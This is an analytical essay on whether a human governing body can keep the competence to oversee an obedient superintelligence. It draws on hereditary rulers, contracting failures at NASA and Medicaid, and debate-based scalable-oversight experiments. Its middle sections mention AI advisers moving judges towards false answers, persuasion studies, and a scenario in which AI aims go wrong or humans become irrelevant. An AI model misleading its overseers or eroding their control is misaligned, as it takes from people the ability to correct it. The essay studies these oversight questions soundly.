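Besley and Reynal-Querol explain the result by motive. Suppose a ruler values a child's succession at B, and good policy costs the ruler c in effort or forgone plunder. The elite that decides the succession will certainly accept the child if the ruler has governed well. If not, it will accept the child only if the child happens to be popular, which has probability p. Governing well therefore raises the chance of succession from p to 1, and it is worth the trouble when

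(1 − p)B > c

In support of this, they found that hereditary rule was more likely to end after several years of poor growth.

Besley and Reynal-Querol warn against reading their growth figures as cause and effect. They compared leaders within the same country, which removes the effect of its permanent advantages, but a family may hold on to power because times are good. Their result doesn't contradict the one about monarchs, because Ottinger and Voigtländer compared able heirs with less able heirs, while Besley and Reynal-Querol compared heirs with people who seized or won power in some other way. An heir with a motive to govern well may do better than a general without one, and a clever heir may do better still.

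A permanent governing body would probably lack this motive. Its members may care a great deal about their successors, but if nobody outside can block the succession, p is 1 and the left side of the inequality is zero however large B is. Because the superintelligence does the work, c would be much lower, but it wouldn't be zero if governing well required years of study. Commanders might study anyway out of conscience, or because they have to live in the world they govern.

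### With a superintelligence instead of ministers

One could argue from this that a commander's ability would hardly matter. Much of what able monarchs did better was execution, such as running an efficient administration, keeping their finances in order and winning battles. A superintelligence would do all of that equally well for a foolish commander. Carlos II's inability to choose ministers would have done Spain no harm if the only candidate had been superb and loyal. Commanders might become unimportant once the machine is capable enough, as English kings did once Parliament was strong.

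Parliament protected England from bad kings by refusing them money and passing laws they didn't want, not by carrying out their orders well, so comparing it to an obedient superintelligence is misleading. When Charles I ruled without Parliament after 1629, he had to revive old taxes and feudal privileges to raise money, and he still ran short. An obedient superintelligence never refuses, so in this respect its commanders resemble the unconstrained monarchs, whose ability mattered a great deal. They would also lack the practical obstacles, such as an empty treasury and a bad army, that limited the damage a foolish king could do.

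Able monarchs' record in war helps to separate the two effects. They won more of their battles, but they also started or joined fewer foreign wars. The superintelligence could take over winning battles, but the commanders would still decide whether to fight, and a more capable army makes that decision more consequential.

The second reading therefore seems better supported, at least for decisions about what to attempt. How much harm this would do depends on whether commanders listen to the superintelligence. It would tell them when a war was unwise, which many courtiers didn't dare to do. None of these rulers had an adviser that was both honest and nearly always right, so their history can't show how often a poor ruler would have ignored one.

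A body of fifty is also partly protected against incapable rulers, as a kingdom was not. If its members' abilities vary independently and its decisions reflect their average, that average varies only about a seventh as much as one person's ability (1/√50, or 0.14). Even if the estimate for monarchs applied in full, a typical difference in the body's ability would then change territory by about 2 per cent rather than 16.

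But averaging only removes differences between members. If all fifty grew up in the same palace, never worked outside it and learned from the same predecessors, they would tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge, and adding more members would not fill them.

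## Organisations that contract out work and then cannot judge it

Government agencies now hire private firms that understand the work better than they do, much as a king might have left the government to a good minister. The agency decides what it wants, the firm does the work, and the agency has to judge whether it got what it wanted. This is probably the closest existing parallel to commanding an obedient superintelligence, although contractors have interests of their own. It is also common enough for researchers to measure the results. The US federal government spends twice as much on contractors as on its own employees, according to Communications of the ACM's *As Government Outsources More IT, Highly Skilled In-House Technologists Are More Essential*.

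### How an agency loses track of its own work

An agency that pays firms to design its roads or write its software needs fewer engineers, so it may not replace those who retire, and their tacit knowledge leaves with them. The remaining staff spend their days on contracts instead of designs and find it harder to describe the next job precisely, so they may hire consultants to do it. They cannot test the finished work themselves, which leaves the contractor's own reports as the only evidence, and anyone who suspects a fault cannot prove it.

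American highway departments provide some evidence for the early steps. Liscow, Slattery and Nober (2025), in *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs*, surveyed 123 state officials and 211 road contractors. Understaffing worried 88 per cent of the officials and 59 per cent of the contractors, and most of both groups said that relying on consultants raised costs. One respondent complained that departments invite bids on projects with many details missing. SSTI's *Investments in DOT staff can lower project costs* (2023) quotes another as saying that contractors treat unclear specifications as a risk and raise their prices to cover it.

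The later steps are easier to see in public benefits. In 2023, American states had to resume renewing people's enrolment in Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, after a pause during the pandemic. Communications of the ACM describes one state whose staff couldn't read the code of their own system. They could check the latest changes only by writing a few tests by hand. For everything else they relied on the vendor's reports, which neither side trusted much and the vendor hadn't updated in years. When workers began to suspect that a recent change had introduced errors, they had only anecdotes as evidence, which the vendor dismissed. Outside researchers studying the programme then found a widespread pattern of odd results that only a bug could explain.

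A worse error affected 29 states and Washington, DC. The rules required the software to check each person's eligibility, but it checked whole households, so 500,000 people, mostly children, temporarily lost their insurance. An article in Communications of the ACM attributes how long such errors last partly to a shortage of staff who can read code. This is plausible, but it is the opinion of people who advise governments on technology and want them to hire more technologists. The article also doesn't compare these states with any that kept their programmers.

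### NASA and its contractors

Engineers have made the same complaint for decades. *Stop Outsourcing Know-How*, an opinion piece in Government Executive, argues that American agencies have lost their "decision competence", the ability to decide what the problem is, choose an approach and check the solution. It argues that engineers become competent by doing the work rather than watching others do it, and that the defence department and NASA had become experts in contract paperwork. Its examples are the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the collapse of the A-12, a navy aircraft project that cost billions.

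Challenger is an awkward example because the contractor's engineers understood the danger and told the customer about it. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that it was too cold to fly. NASA officials challenged this advice, and the company's managers then withdrew it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the official inquiry into the loss of a second shuttle in 2003, supports the argument more directly. It concluded that years of job cuts and outsourcing had removed the "hands-on systems knowledge" that once enabled NASA to oversee safety. IFPTE, a union that represents NASA engineers, quotes this conclusion and had an obvious interest in it. The board also found NASA's managers and engineers overconfident and too ready to defer to cumbersome regulations, so outsourcing was only one cause among several.

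NASA reached a similar conclusion about itself in 2026. In 2014 it had hired two companies to build spacecraft that would carry astronauts to the International Space Station, paying Boeing $4.2 billion and SpaceX $2.6 billion. In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner lost several thrusters while approaching the station with two people on board, and for a time the crew couldn't fully control it. They docked, and NASA later brought the spacecraft back empty. *Message from Jared Isaacman* (Isaacman, 2026), a letter to staff from NASA's administrator, blames the agency as well as Boeing. It says NASA had managed the contract in a "limited-touch" way and so knew too little about the spacecraft's systems to certify it as safe.

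In *NASA on Starliner*, a post on a space news blog, Zimmerman makes the good objection that SpaceX had the same freedom and built a capsule that works. NASA's inspector general reports in *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* that SpaceX won certification in 2020 and has since completed twelve crewed missions. NASA's ignorance did little harm when the supplier was good. A superintelligence would be a far better supplier than SpaceX, so any worry about its commanders has to rest on something other than faulty work.

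NASA was partly responsible for what went wrong with Starliner. It never used its limited contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator, and the inspector general found that it had at first been overconfident because of Boeing's experience. Commanders might also fail to check, since they would have much better grounds for confidence than NASA had. According to Isaacman, NASA badly wanted two different spacecraft, so that one could fly if the other couldn't, and this influenced its judgment of the risks. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, some people felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Commanders could become attached to a project in the same way, no matter how truthful the machine that built it.

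### The intelligent customer

In Britain, a company that runs a nuclear site may contract out much of its work but not its responsibility for safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) therefore expects it to remain an "intelligent customer", an organisation able to specify, supervise and accept the work it pays for. The definition in ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for the regulator's inspectors, has five parts, and all five have a counterpart in the plan to protect a river delta from flooding:

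| What the customer must be able to do | What this means in the delta | What a superintelligence could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Understand where and when work is needed | Decide whether the present risk of flooding is acceptable | Estimating the risk |
| Specify the work | Choose what to protect, for whom and for how long | Turning those choices into a design |
| Understand and set standards | Choose between dikes for a hundred-year flood and dikes for a ten-thousand-year flood | Working out what each would cost and prevent |
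| Supervise and control the work | Stop or change the work if it no longer serves its purpose | Nearly all of it |
| Review, evaluate and accept the work | Decide whether the finished barrier, and its effect on the marsh, is what they wanted | Testing and measuring |

The company doesn't need enough knowledge to do the detailed work itself. If a contractor analyses the safety of a reactor, the company must be able to tell whether the method and data are appropriate, understand the limits of the analysis and challenge it. It must also be able to lead the presentation of the safety argument to the regulator, rather than rely on the contractor to answer the questions. ONR calls the company's board the "ultimate" intelligent customer and expects its members to be trained in the role. *Intelligent customer capability*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, links the idea to "corporate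 memory", and therefore to staff turnover and succession.

Inspectors check all this by picking particular pieces of work and asking the company how it decided that it needed outside expertise, where the specification came from, why it chose the contractor, and how it judged that the result was good enough. They also look at whether the company has formally appointed competent people to the role, whether it could cope if one of them left, and whether those people hand over properly when a project moves from one phase to the next.

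An inspector visiting the commanders could skip the questions about choosing and watching the contractor, but the commanders would find the question about the specification much harder. If they could say only that the machine had proposed hundred-year dikes and they had agreed, they would not be intelligent customers in ONR's sense. A better answer would explain why they accepted a 63 per cent chance of at least one larger flood in a century, and what they would have had to give up to reduce that chance.

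It is debatable whether the superintelligence's knowledge should count as the commanders' own. When a company builds a new reactor, ONR treats the firm that designs it as an outside resource, however long the firm stays involved, and expects the company to acquire the necessary knowledge itself. But ONR lets a company count "embedded" contractors, who train and work under the company's own arrangements, as part of its core capability. A superintelligence that serves permanently and has no interests of its own looks more like an embedded contractor than a design firm. Even so, ONR makes the board responsible for what any of these contractors do, and a board has to form its own view of which risks are worth taking.

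ONR developed its guidance with accidents and botched projects in mind, and says that decisions about contractors contributed directly to problems at new nuclear power stations in France and Finland, the Buncefield oil depot fire in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010. The rule also depends on an inspector outside the company who can tell good answers from bad and act on the bad ones. A governing body with nobody above it would have no such inspector.

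### What a competent buyer is worth

In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2019) studied how a buyer's competence affects contract outcomes, using 122,533 US federal contracts for services and construction between 2010 and 2015. The average contract was supposed to take 244 days and took 486. They measured the competence of each of 96 bureaus by averaging its employees' ratings of the quality of their own unit's work, taken from an annual federal survey.

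Competent agencies take on harder work, so simply comparing agencies' results is misleading. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the highest ratings, yet their contracts ran later and further over budget than those of the two lowest-rated agencies. Decarolis and colleagues therefore studied what happened after the deaths of relatively young, well-paid managers and other office staff, which affect a bureau's competence for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of its contracts. They estimated that one standard deviation more competence reduced delays by 23 per cent and cost overruns by 29 per cent, and roughly halved the number of renegotiations. If every bureau had been as competent as one of NASA's research centres, which was in the top tenth, overruns would have been $14.7 billion lower, about a third of the total.

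These effects are large, but "competence" here means more than knowledge. Decarolis and colleagues include good management and the ability to absorb a death in the office, which can delay a contract simply by leaving nobody in charge of it. They suspect that cooperation within the office matters more than skill. The study is therefore stronger evidence that good management by the customer improves results than that the customer's knowledge does.

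Research on highways separates these a little better. *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Nober and Slattery, 2024) compared the cost of resurfacing roads across the 50 states. States with one standard deviation more highway staff per head had 16 per cent lower costs. States with one standard deviation more concern about the expense of consultants had almost 20 per cent higher costs. Each additional change expected after the contract was signed was associated with about $25,000 more per lane-mile. The researchers stress that these are correlations, and states differ in many other ways.

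Their later study, *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs*, followed individual engineers on about 1,700 projects in California. Each project had a head, who was in charge from planning to completion, and a construction head, who dealt with the contractor during construction. The researchers measured an engineer's quality by the part of the engineer's pay that job title and year didn't explain. This measure is crude, but in a rigid pay system it probably reflects experience and performance.

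Moving from a project head at the 25th percentile of quality to one at the 75th lowered the cost by 14 per cent, or $384,000 on the median project. Better construction heads reduced overruns but made no clear difference to the total cost. Liscow and colleagues explain that decisions made during planning limit what a construction head can do. If the plans call for the wrong thing, close supervision mostly just keeps it within budget.

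Losing experienced engineers also raised costs. When an extra 1 per cent of a district's engineers retired, its average project cost rose by 4.3 per cent. California has about 7,000 highway engineers in 12 districts, so 1 per cent of an average district's engineers is about six people, which seems very few for such a large effect. The median project's cost rose by only 2.3 per cent, which could be chance.

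All these studies measure delays and costs, which indicate how well an agency bought what it set out to buy, but they don't assess whether the road was worth resurfacing. A superintelligence would presumably finish every project on time whoever was in charge, so the figures don't apply to its commanders. The California result is still suggestive, because the quality of the person involved before the work began mattered most, and commanders would still make the earliest decisions.

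### A contractor with no interests of its own

Much of the harm in these cases would disappear if the contractor were truthful and had nothing to gain. The Medicaid vendor could dismiss complaints because only it could inspect the system. An obedient superintelligence would confirm the bug as soon as a worker asked. It wouldn't charge more for a vague order, and it would correct many bad specifications because it follows intent. If it were ordered to check households' eligibility under a rule that applies to individuals, it would point out the mistake.

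A superintelligence couldn't repair a specification that is bad because the customer hasn't worked out what it wants. Communications of the ACM describes a state agency that advertised social services and wanted to be sure its advertisements didn't widen existing disparities in who used the services. The agency had trouble saying which analyses it needed, and didn't know that the basic one, a breakdown of the results by demographic group, was easy. A superintelligence would produce the breakdown in a moment. The agency would then have to decide which groups mattered, and how many people it was willing to miss overall to reach those groups more evenly. If it left this vague, the machine would have to guess, and the agency might accept the guess without realising there had been a choice.

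Changes of mind are a related problem. The highway officials and contractors named changes to a project's scope as the main reason for cost overruns. A superintelligence could make many such changes cheap, and it could catch many mistakes by showing the commanders a convincing simulation of the finished barrier before anyone poured concrete. But if the commanders realised only in year fifteen that they cared about the fishing villages, the machine could not restore a community that had moved away, even though it could remove the barrier.

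Much outsourcing works well, even when the customer knows little. About half of the federal contracts that Decarolis and colleagues studied had neither a delay nor a cost overrun. Some work is easy to describe and inspect, such as putting an inch of asphalt on five miles of flat road. Competition also protects a customer who couldn't do the work itself. Liscow and colleagues found that each additional bidder was associated with 8.3 per cent lower costs, and their California study found that the quality of the state's engineers mattered most where competition was weak. A customer can also judge contractors by their results. Zimmerman advises NASA to stop buying from companies that let it down, which it can do without understanding how thrusters work.

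Without competition, commanders would lack the comparisons it provides, though they wouldn't need it to protect them from a greedy supplier. A highway department can look at what a neighbouring state ordered and how it turned out. A single permanent governing body would have no neighbours, so it couldn't look at a place where somebody else had chosen differently.

An agency that has outsourced too much can also recover its knowledge by hiring people who have it. NASA Watch's *NASA Announces A New Directive* (2026) reproduces a February 2026 order that aims to correct the agency's "over-reliance on outsourced engineering and staffing". NASA is converting contractor jobs to civil service jobs, which Isaacman describes in Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* as regaining "lost muscle memory". It can do this because the engineers it needs have spent their careers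 doing the work for other employers. Commanders could not do the same after a superintelligence had done all their work for a few generations, because nobody with the experience would be left to hire.

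## Whether a person can judge work they could not do

Commanders who had grown up with a superintelligence could not design a dike. If people can judge only work they could have done themselves, these commanders could judge almost nothing. But much of what they had forgotten wouldn't matter if judging work is a separate ability from doing it. Greek writers argued about this in the fourth century BC, using slaves and ships as examples.

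### Masters, farmers and sailors

Aristotle, who defended slavery, writes in *Politics* that the master need only know how to order what the slave must know how to do. He finds nothing "great or wonderful" in this knowledge, and notes that people who can afford a steward leave the job to him and take up philosophy or politics. He also imagines tools that do their own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", much as an obedient superintelligence would, and says that masters who had them would not need slaves.

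But Aristotle was talking about households, and he opens the same book by rejecting the idea that a master and a statesman need the same abilities. Where free people govern their equals, he expects a commander to have served under someone else first, as a cavalry general does. His low standard would therefore apply to the governing body as master of its machine, but not as statesman to the several million people in the river delta.

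Xenophon's *Oeconomicus*, a dialogue about running an estate, sets a higher standard for the master. Its gentleman farmer, Ischomachus, employs a bailiff to manage the farm, but he holds that a careless master can't make careful servants and that a master has to inspect the work. He repeats a saying that nothing fattens a horse like the master's eye. Much of this is about laziness and theft, which would not be problems with an obedient superintelligence. Another argument doesn't depend on bad servants. A diligent bailiff who doesn't know what to do, or when, is like a doctor who visits the patient early and late without knowing the treatment. Socrates agrees that a farm manager must understand farming. The same argument would apply to a commander who attended every briefing without understanding any of them.

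In the *Republic*, Plato describes a ship whose captain is big and strong but a little deaf, short-sighted and not much good at navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer. They praise as a pilot anyone who helps them seize the ship, and dismiss the real pilot as a star-gazer and a babbler. In this story, people who don't know an art can't recognise someone who does. A superintelligence would solve this problem, since the best navigator would already be at the helm and everyone would know it. But the crew would still have to choose a port, and they would need to know that winter affects the routes before they could think to ask the pilot which ones were safe then.

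Aristotle has a good answer to Plato, which is that users are the best judges of some products. A householder judges a house better than its builder does, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook does. This is probably the best ancient argument that commanders can judge work they could not do, but it works only for qualities that the user experiences. The guest can tell whether the fish tastes good, but not whether it will make everyone ill tomorrow. Also, farmers and villagers, rather than commanders, are the main users of a flood barrier, and they include people who will live there in ninety years.

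### Deferring to someone who knows more

Modern philosophers have asked a similar question about experts. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that a layperson can rationally believe an expert's claim even if they haven't done the research behind it, couldn't do it, and can't follow the expert's reasons. This is because the layperson can have good reasons to think the expert has good reasons. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

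Experts depend on one another in the same way, so even in advanced research it is normal for people to judge work they could not do. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and the team looked through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind it wanted. No single person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number.

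Hardwig argues that a layperson may raise an objection, but only the expert can tell whether it is any good, so the rational layperson gives way even if the objection still seems sound. He makes exceptions for cases where the expert may be biased, lying or protecting colleagues, but none of these applies to an obedient superintelligence. If a commander feared that the dikes would fail, and the superintelligence considered this and answered that they would hold, then by Hardwig's argument, the commander would have to drop the matter.

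This would leave little room for a veto on factual grounds. But Hardwig's argument covers only claims for which there can be evidence, such as whether the dikes will hold. It does not fully cover whether holding back the sea is worth the farmers' land, which is at least partly a question of values.

People also find it hard to reason from beliefs they hold on trust. Hardwig asks whether someone could know on a physicist's word that a quark is a fundamental particle, without understanding what that means. Perhaps they could, but they couldn't infer anything from it. A commander may likewise know that the dikes meet the hundred-year standard without seeing what that implies for the coming century. The superintelligence could point out that implication, but it would have more trouble supplying every inference an informed listener would make.

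### When every expert is the same machine

Hardwig accepts that when experts disagree, a layperson may have to suspend belief or choose without a rational basis. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) is more hopeful and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts: their arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, the opinions of people qualified to assess them (including whoever awarded their degrees), signs of bias, and their track records. A governing body could try to get rival expert opinions by consulting several copies of its superintelligence, or by ordering one copy to defend a plan and another to attack it, but some of Goldman's evidence would then be worthless.

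The number of experts who agree is the clearest case. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and uses Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief, to show that the followers add nothing. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim H. The odds that H is true should then rise by a factor of

[P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X does and H is false)]

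where the upright bar means "given that". A follower agrees with the guru whether or not H is true, so the second fraction is 1. Say that X accepts 90 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, and that H starts at even odds. X's belief raises the probability of H to 90 per cent. An equally good and independent Y raises it to about 99 per cent. If Y is a copy of X with the same information, it stays at 90, and a thousand copies would leave it there too.

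Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that agreement between dependent experts is generally worthless, and objects to an assumption in Goldman's proof. But identical copies with identical information are about as dependent as experts can be, so Goldman seems right that their agreement is worthless. The commanders could make the copies partly independent by giving one the tide records and another the land surveys. Every copy would still obey the same standing orders, so a forgotten spending cap would distort all their plans.

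Goldman treats qualifications as a form of agreement among experts, so they are no more useful than other forms of agreement. Only another copy of a superintelligence would be able to examine it.

Bias is often easier for a novice to detect. Goldman cites a study of reports on cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. No copy of the machine would have a stake in the answer, but the people instructing it might. A commander from the port city could tell one copy to make the best possible case for the barrier, and anyone reading its report would need to take that into account.

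Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but everyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A superintelligence would soon have a superb record, and commanders would be right to trust it. But the copies would all share that record, so the record couldn't help anyone choose between them.

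The arguments on each side are the commander's most reliable evidence. Goldman points out that a novice who can't follow a dispute may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Relying on this is normally risky, because a trained speaker can sound better informed than a real authority. But two copies of one machine would be equally quick and polished, so if one ran out of replies, it would most likely have the weaker case. Using copies therefore helps here, as long as the commander can tell a reply from a change of subject.

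Goldman's evidence helps people decide whom to believe, but the commanders would already know to believe their machine. If every copy truthfully reported that the barrier would work and so would moving the port inland, the commanders would still have to compare the plans themselves.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Richard Juggins's essay *What Success Might Look Like* gives an optimistic account of how a person might judge work they could not do. Alice runs a company that owns a superintelligence, and she can't understand its research. Her AI assistant, Bob, spends the night turning the research into demonstrations and tries them out on a human colleague. In the morning he takes her through them for several hours and alters the models as she asks questions. They settle on a few decisions for her to make, and she thinks about them over lunch.

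Juggins argues that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. People can't make most of the products they buy, but they can often tell when one doesn't work. Alice doesn't need to know how the machine gets its results, only how they affect the parts of the world she knows. Juggins contrasts this with a comedy sketch in which clients ask an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The clients should have discussed their goals, which they understood, and left the drawing to the expert.

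Some work is much easier to check than to do. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to make 8,633, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 × 97 is correct. No such check can settle whether a flood plan is good, because any one of its thousands of consequences could be bad enough to spoil it, and finding that one may be nearly as hard as making the plan. Commanders are also less likely than shoppers to discover faults through use, because most would retire before a flood tested their dikes.

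Juggins accepts that evaluating work is sometimes harder than doing it, and says people must then work with the AI to reshape the problem until they can deal with it. This sounds right, but it requires competence, and it depends on what the person already knows. Bob can tell Alice that an enormous installation under a mountain range is a data centre, because she knows what a data centre is. A commander who knows that rivers carry silt could grasp the trouble with the delta in a few minutes. One who had never thought about rivers could understand it too, but would take longer, and on a busy day might settle for hearing that the land would be safe for a century.

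Juggins acknowledges that much depends on effort. Alice could stop trying, and the AIs would still do everything well for a long time. Juggins thinks that if everybody stopped trying, the system would eventually fail, either because the AIs' aims went wrong or because humans became irrelevant. Perfect obedience rules out only the first failure. Juggins's world also has safeguards that a single governing body would lack. AIs built by another company check Bob's work, an international institution polices people who don't bother to understand their AIs, and Bob himself might lodge a complaint if Alice ignored his demonstrations. An obedient superintelligence would complain about its commanders' laziness only if they had asked it to.

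### Experiments with debating machines

AI researchers have tested whether people can judge claims by an adviser who knows more than they do. Much of this work uses debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, who may be a person or another AI, picks the winner. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. An obedient superintelligence wouldn't lie, but commanders could still order a debate to reveal a plan's weaknesses.

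In studies up to 2024, debate helped judges more reliably when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. According to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without hidden information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the early benefit therefore probably came from debaters giving the judge facts, which a truthful superintelligence would provide without a debate.

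Later experiments used claims the judges already had opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Reading a debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while talking to a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3 per cent.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people recruited online. The experiments covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief about their subject. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate about them, and then chose again. In the debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words.

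| What happened between the two choices | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with one adviser, assigned either answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Reading a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Reading a debate, then combining people's votes | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same, with confident people's votes counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate were statistically significant, but people who had read the debate were still wrong in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Some of the improvement may not be learning. A group that starts at 41 per cent accuracy because of mistaken beliefs would move towards 50 if the debate only made people doubt those beliefs and guess instead.

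Of all the individuals who read a debate, 61 per cent were right, compared with 75 per cent of the roughly one in four who were most sure of their answer. People who discussed the debate did no better afterwards than before (62 per cent against 63), so the benefit of having many judges came from counting their separate opinions. This gives some support to Aristotle's claim, in the same passage as the feast, that a crowd of ordinary people may judge as well as experts or better.

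Carro and colleagues also ran panels of AI judges. In panels of seven copies of one model, outnumbered judges who were right switched to the majority's answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong changed to the correct answer only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, and outnumbered judges switched 11.1 per cent of the time when they were right and 27.8 per cent of the time when they were wrong. This may be relevant to commanders who all had the same upbringing, though nobody knows whether similar people behave like a panel of identical models.

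A judge's ability seems to matter more than the debaters'. In the debates described in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), AI judges with greater general ability chose correctly more often, while the debaters' strength made hardly any difference. If that holds for people, a better machine would not make up for a weaker commander. But the experiment measured the general ability of AI models, and a commander could be very intelligent and still know nothing about rivers.

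In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied a task closer to approving a plan. One AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of the five combinations of models. The share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected hardly any more of the right ones. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange.

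Adding a critic made no difference in the other two combinations. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the solution much less often once it had a critic. It treated the critic's opinion as testimony and summarised it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say. But it is easy to imagine a committee behaving the same way, and commanders who called for a critic and then stopped thinking would be in a worse position than they realised.

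Judging was harder in most of these experiments than it would be with an obedient superintelligence. Half of what people read in Carro's debates was an able defence of a falsehood, they had only a few hundred words to go on, and they couldn't ask questions. A commander could take months to reach a judgement. But the participants' task was easier in one respect, because one of the two options was always correct.

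### Being convinced and being informed

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debating champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But a persuasive explanation can convince someone without making them any better at telling a good plan from a bad one.

In Carro's experiments, an AI judge (Claude Sonnet 4) talked with a single adviser that defended the false statement half the time. When the judge started with the correct general belief about a subject, the conversation lowered its accuracy from 92 to 75 per cent. When it started with the wrong belief, the conversation raised its accuracy from 11 to 21 per cent. Because the adviser moved the judge in both directions, overall accuracy hardly changed.

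An obedient superintelligence would not defend a falsehood unless its commanders ordered it to, so its arguments would usually lead them to true beliefs. This is a large advantage over any human adviser. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI debaters are more convincing when they argue for what they believe, so even a staged debate might favour the side the superintelligence believes.

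Commanders can approve a plan because it was presented well, even when everything they were told is true. If all fifty approve the barrier, but would also have approved the inland port had the superintelligence presented it equally well, their approval doesn't show which plan they prefer. To find out, the superintelligence could present both plans, each as attractively as it honestly can, to see whether the commanders choose the same one regardless of the order. A commander who understands the choice should also be able to say what new fact would change it.

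### What a veto is worth

Suppose the commanders do nothing except approve or veto the plans that the superintelligence draws up from their orders. Let b be the share of plans that are bad, meaning that the commanders would regret them if they understood the consequences. They veto a fraction h of the bad plans and, by mistake, a fraction f of the good ones. Stopping a bad plan avoids a loss L, and stopping a good one gives up a gain G. Compared with approving everything, the veto is worth

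bhL − (1 − b)fG

per plan. It does more good than harm when h/f is greater than (1 − b)G / bL.

Say that one plan in a thousand is bad (b = 0.001), and that a bad plan does a hundred times as much harm as a good one does good (L = 100, G = 1). The commanders then need h/f to be at least about 10. They must be ten times as likely to veto a bad plan as a good one. The numbers below are invented, but they show how narrow the margin is:

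| Commander | Bad plans vetoed | Good plans vetoed | Value of the veto per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 80% | 4% | +0.04 |
| Later generation | 50% | 10% | −0.05 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The later commander still catches half of the bad plans, but only one plan in a thousand is bad. In every thousand plans, this commander also rejects about a hundred good ones, so the governing body would do better to approve everything.

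The judges in the debate experiments would fall far short of the required ratio. If we treat a false statement as a bad plan and assume that people err equally often in both directions, a reader who is right 57.6 per cent of the time has an h/f of 0.576 / 0.424, or about 1.4. Even the most confident quarter reach only 3. A critic like the one in Elasky's experiments would help the later commander, but not enough. With h raised from 0.5 to 0.6 and f unchanged at 0.10, the veto would still lose 0.04 per plan.

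This supports the claim that a faithful servant makes competence unnecessary, at least for the veto. Even a perfect judge, who stopped every bad plan and no good ones, would gain only bL, or 0.1 per plan. As plans become more reliable, that gain shrinks and the h/f ratio a commander needs to justify vetoing rises. If only one plan in ten thousand were bad, h/f would have to exceed 100, and the competent commander in the table, whose ratio is 20, should also stop vetoing.

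However, b depends on the commander's orders as well as on the machine. A plan can be bad because the order behind it was bad, as when a commander asks for a century of safety without thinking about what comes after. Suppose that less competent commanders give worse orders, and that this raises the share of bad plans from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. With the later commander's veto in place, the average value of a plan, including both good and harm, is about 0.39. For the competent commander with one bad plan in a thousand, it is 0.94. Without any veto, the average value of the poorly ordered plans would be slightly negative. Most of the value of competence in this example therefore comes from giving better orders, which fits the evidence from Californian road projects that the person in charge of planning matters most.

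The calculation also assumes that every plan is equally dangerous. But for a plan that could do ten thousand times as much harm as good, h/f has to exceed only 0.1, so the later commander's clumsy veto would be well worth having. Commanders who knew their limits could approve school timetables without scrutiny and save their vetoes for enormous or irreversible plans. They would need to know enough to recognize those plans, although the superintelligence could sort most of them.

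A doubtful commander can also send a plan back for a better explanation instead of vetoing it outright. If sending it back loses only a tenth of what the plan would have gained, the later commander's intervention is worth 0.05 − 0.01, or 0.04 per plan, the same as the competent commander's outright veto. This assumes that the commander does not approve the bad plans on the second attempt. The option of sending plans back is still probably the best reason to think that a patient governing body could manage with mediocre judgment.

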